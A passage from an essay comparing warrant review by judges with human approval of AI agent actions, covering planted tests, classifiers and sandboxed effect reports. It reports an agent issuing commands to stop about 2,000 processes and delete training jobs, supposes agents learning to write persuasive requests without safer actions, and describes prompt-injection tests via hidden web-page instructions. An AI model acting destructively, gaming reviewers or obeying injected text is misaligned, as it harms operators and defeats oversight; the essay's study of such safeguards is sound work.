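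The approval rate depends on two unknowns, the quality of the requests and the attention of the reviewer. Utah's 98% approval rate could come from excellent applications and careful judges, or from mediocre applications and judges who miss most of the faults. The same is true of the British commissioners' refusal rate of about one in 680 applications for interception and hacking.

A higher refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. A programmer who refused 3% of prompts at random would match the average Claude Code user's refusal rate but catch only 3% of the bad prompts.

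### Whether review deters weak requests

The best defence of a high approval rate is that people don't submit weak requests. An officer who expects a judge to read the affidavit has a reason to gather more evidence first and to drop a case that would embarrass them. Review could then be valuable even if the judge almost never refused.

Some support for this comes from Utah, where several officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they had a strong sense of which judges to avoid. They sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Strict judges evidently affect what officers send them, but in these cases the officer still made the application to another judge.

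Researchers could use the duty rota to test the defence. In half of Utah's districts, each judge is on duty for a week at a time. If strict judges deter weak applications, officers should send fewer applications during a strict judge's week, and a larger share of the resulting searches should find what the officers were looking for. A jump in applications the following week would mean that officers had only waited. The best test would be to assign each application to a judge at random after the officer submits it, so that officers can't wait for a lenient judge.

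A company can run the test directly on agents. It can give many copies of an agent the same tasks, tell half of them that a strict reviewer will check their requests, and have experts grade everything the agents propose. The experts should not know which group a request came from. Any effect would have to come from the agent's instructions or training, because an agent does not fear embarrassment. An agent trained on a reviewer's decisions may learn to write more persuasive requests without proposing safer actions.

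### Why later courts seldom correct a bad warrant

A careless approval would do less damage if someone reliably caught it later, and some magistrates have assumed that someone would. A Virginia survey from the 1970s recorded the view that magistrates should generally issue the warrant because the police know the facts best and the trial judge will consider the merits.

The trial judge, however, gives considerable weight to the magistrate's decision. In *Gates*, the US Supreme Court told later courts to treat a magistrate's finding of probable cause with great deference. It went further in *United States v. Leon* (1984). California police had searched several homes for drugs under a warrant from a state judge. Lower courts found the affidavit too weak, partly because it relied on an informant whose reliability nobody had established. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the evidence,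 by six votes to three, because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant.

The court reasoned that judges exclude evidence to deter police misconduct. An officer who obtains a warrant and obeys it has done what the law requires, so excluding the evidence would punish the officer for the judge's mistake. The exception does not apply if the officer misled the judge, if the judge abandoned a neutral role, or if the affidavit or warrant was so poor that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

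This is fair to the officer, but it makes the first review much more important. A judge who signs in 40 seconds protects the search almost as well as one who studies the affidavit for an hour. The defendant gains little by proving a fault unless it is obvious.

Successful challenges were already rare before *Leon*. A 1983 study of about 7,500 criminal cases in three states found that defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of them and succeeded in 0.69%, or about 50 cases. Those figures include searches without warrants.

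Judges also learn little from their mistakes. After a search, the officer returns a list of what they found, but the judges de Figueiredo and colleagues interviewed described no system that encouraged them to read it, so a judge could approve hundreds of fruitless searches without knowing it.

Companies can repeat the error in *Leon* when they investigate an accident. If investigators stop once they find that an engineer clicked "approve", the click protects everyone involved and nobody learns why the bad request was approved. They should also look at what the engineer saw, how long it was on the screen and how many other requests came before it.

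### Fewer requests, and whole plans

The most obvious remedy for inattention is to ask people for approval less often. In the earlier example of a database deletion with no undo, the expected loss without review was $8,000. A reviewer who catches 17% of wrong deletions prevents $1,360 of that loss, and one who catches 5% prevents $400. If the 50 prompts in between cause the whole decline, each prompt raises the expected loss by about $19. That is far more than the $1 the same example allowed for delay and the reviewer's time on a routine file edit.

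A company should therefore remove every prompt that is not worth the attention it takes. But this will not be enough, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

Approving plans reduces the number of requests and seems to get more attention for each. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it does not show that people notice dangers in plans, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. A 30-step plan could also be as easy to skim as an affidavit. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in single prompts, so a useful next experiment would be to repeat the trial with one dangerous step hidden in a plan.

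### Testing the reviewers

Planted test cases measure the share of bad requests that a reviewer catches, which approval rates cannot measure. Airports already do this by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray screens that security staff watch. A company could occasionally insert a fake request to delete a live database, block it whatever the reviewer answers, and tell the reviewer immediately afterwards that it was a test. Without this feedback, a reviewer may work for months without learning that they missed a dangerous request, because real ones are rare.

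The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them as tests. The company also needs plenty of them. If a team catches 10 out of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Most individual reviewers will never see enough tests to be scored fairly, so it makes more sense to use the results to judge the system than to discipline the reviewer.

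Courts would find it harder to use fake applications, because each one would need a false affidavit. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits instead, in which a second judge reviews all of a colleague's decisions from a particular hour. An audit shows where the two judges disagree, but not always which one is right.

Publishing reading times is easy and exposes reviews that were too fast for anyone to have read the request, such as 2,700 words in 46 seconds. When the researchers showed their results to judges, some were shocked that any review took less than a minute. Reading times work best as a warning sign. If a court or company sets a minimum, a busy reviewer can open the request, do something else, and approve it when the time is up. The researchers oppose a compulsory timer for this reason, and because it would delay every officer without making any judge read more.

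The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported another proposal, to require judges to explain in writing why they approved each warrant. But a judge could write "the affidavit shows probable cause" without much thought, and an engineer reviewing an AI agent's action can now have a language model write the reasons. A question about a specific fact is harder to answer without looking. For example, before approving a deletion, the engineer might have to enter the date of the latest backup, which the program can check against the record.

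### Second readers and automated checks

Adding a second human reviewer still leaves most dangerous commands uncaught if both reviewers are inattentive. Two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would together catch about 25%. It would take five such people to catch half. In practice they would probably catch fewer, since each may rely on the others to check.

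An automated check does not get tired. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person might have noticed them too, but they came late in a long session, which is when the testers in the trial performed worst.

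Automated checks can also get credit for preventing harm the agent would have avoided anyway. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could make agents do harm. In auto mode, none of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the check.

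Software can also filter requests before a person sees them. Suppose a classifier catches 89% of the 20 bad requests in the earlier set of 1,000. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. At those rates, the classifier would send a person about 22 requests, 18 of them bad. Someone who gets so few requests and knows that most are bad has good reason to read them. The filter works much less well when instructions are ambiguous. At the rates in AmPermBench, the person would receive about 320 requests, only six of them bad.

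Better evidence could help both kinds of reviewer decide. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox, then gives the approver a short report of what changed. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The report showed that the tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another test, a routine database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

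With the report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent used the reason it received to finish each task safely. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of the run. The typical decision still took about three seconds, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The approver in these tests was an AI model, so we don't know whether the reports would help a tired engineer. A sandbox also has to stop an email or a payment from leaving, so it cannot show what the recipient would do.

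A person who reviews only what the classifier flags never sees what it wrongly allows, however carefully they read. For the gravest acts, such as deleting a live database, the program should send every request to a person, whether or not the classifier objects. It should show the effects report first and, as with two human reviewers, hide the classifier's verdict until the person has answered.

The company also needs to plant bad requests among these as tests, because the reviewer may still miss most of them. If the tests show that the reviewer does miss most of them, the company should stop counting the reviewer's approval as a safeguard. It could add a delay during which anyone can cancel the deletion, or remove the agent's ability to delete live databases.
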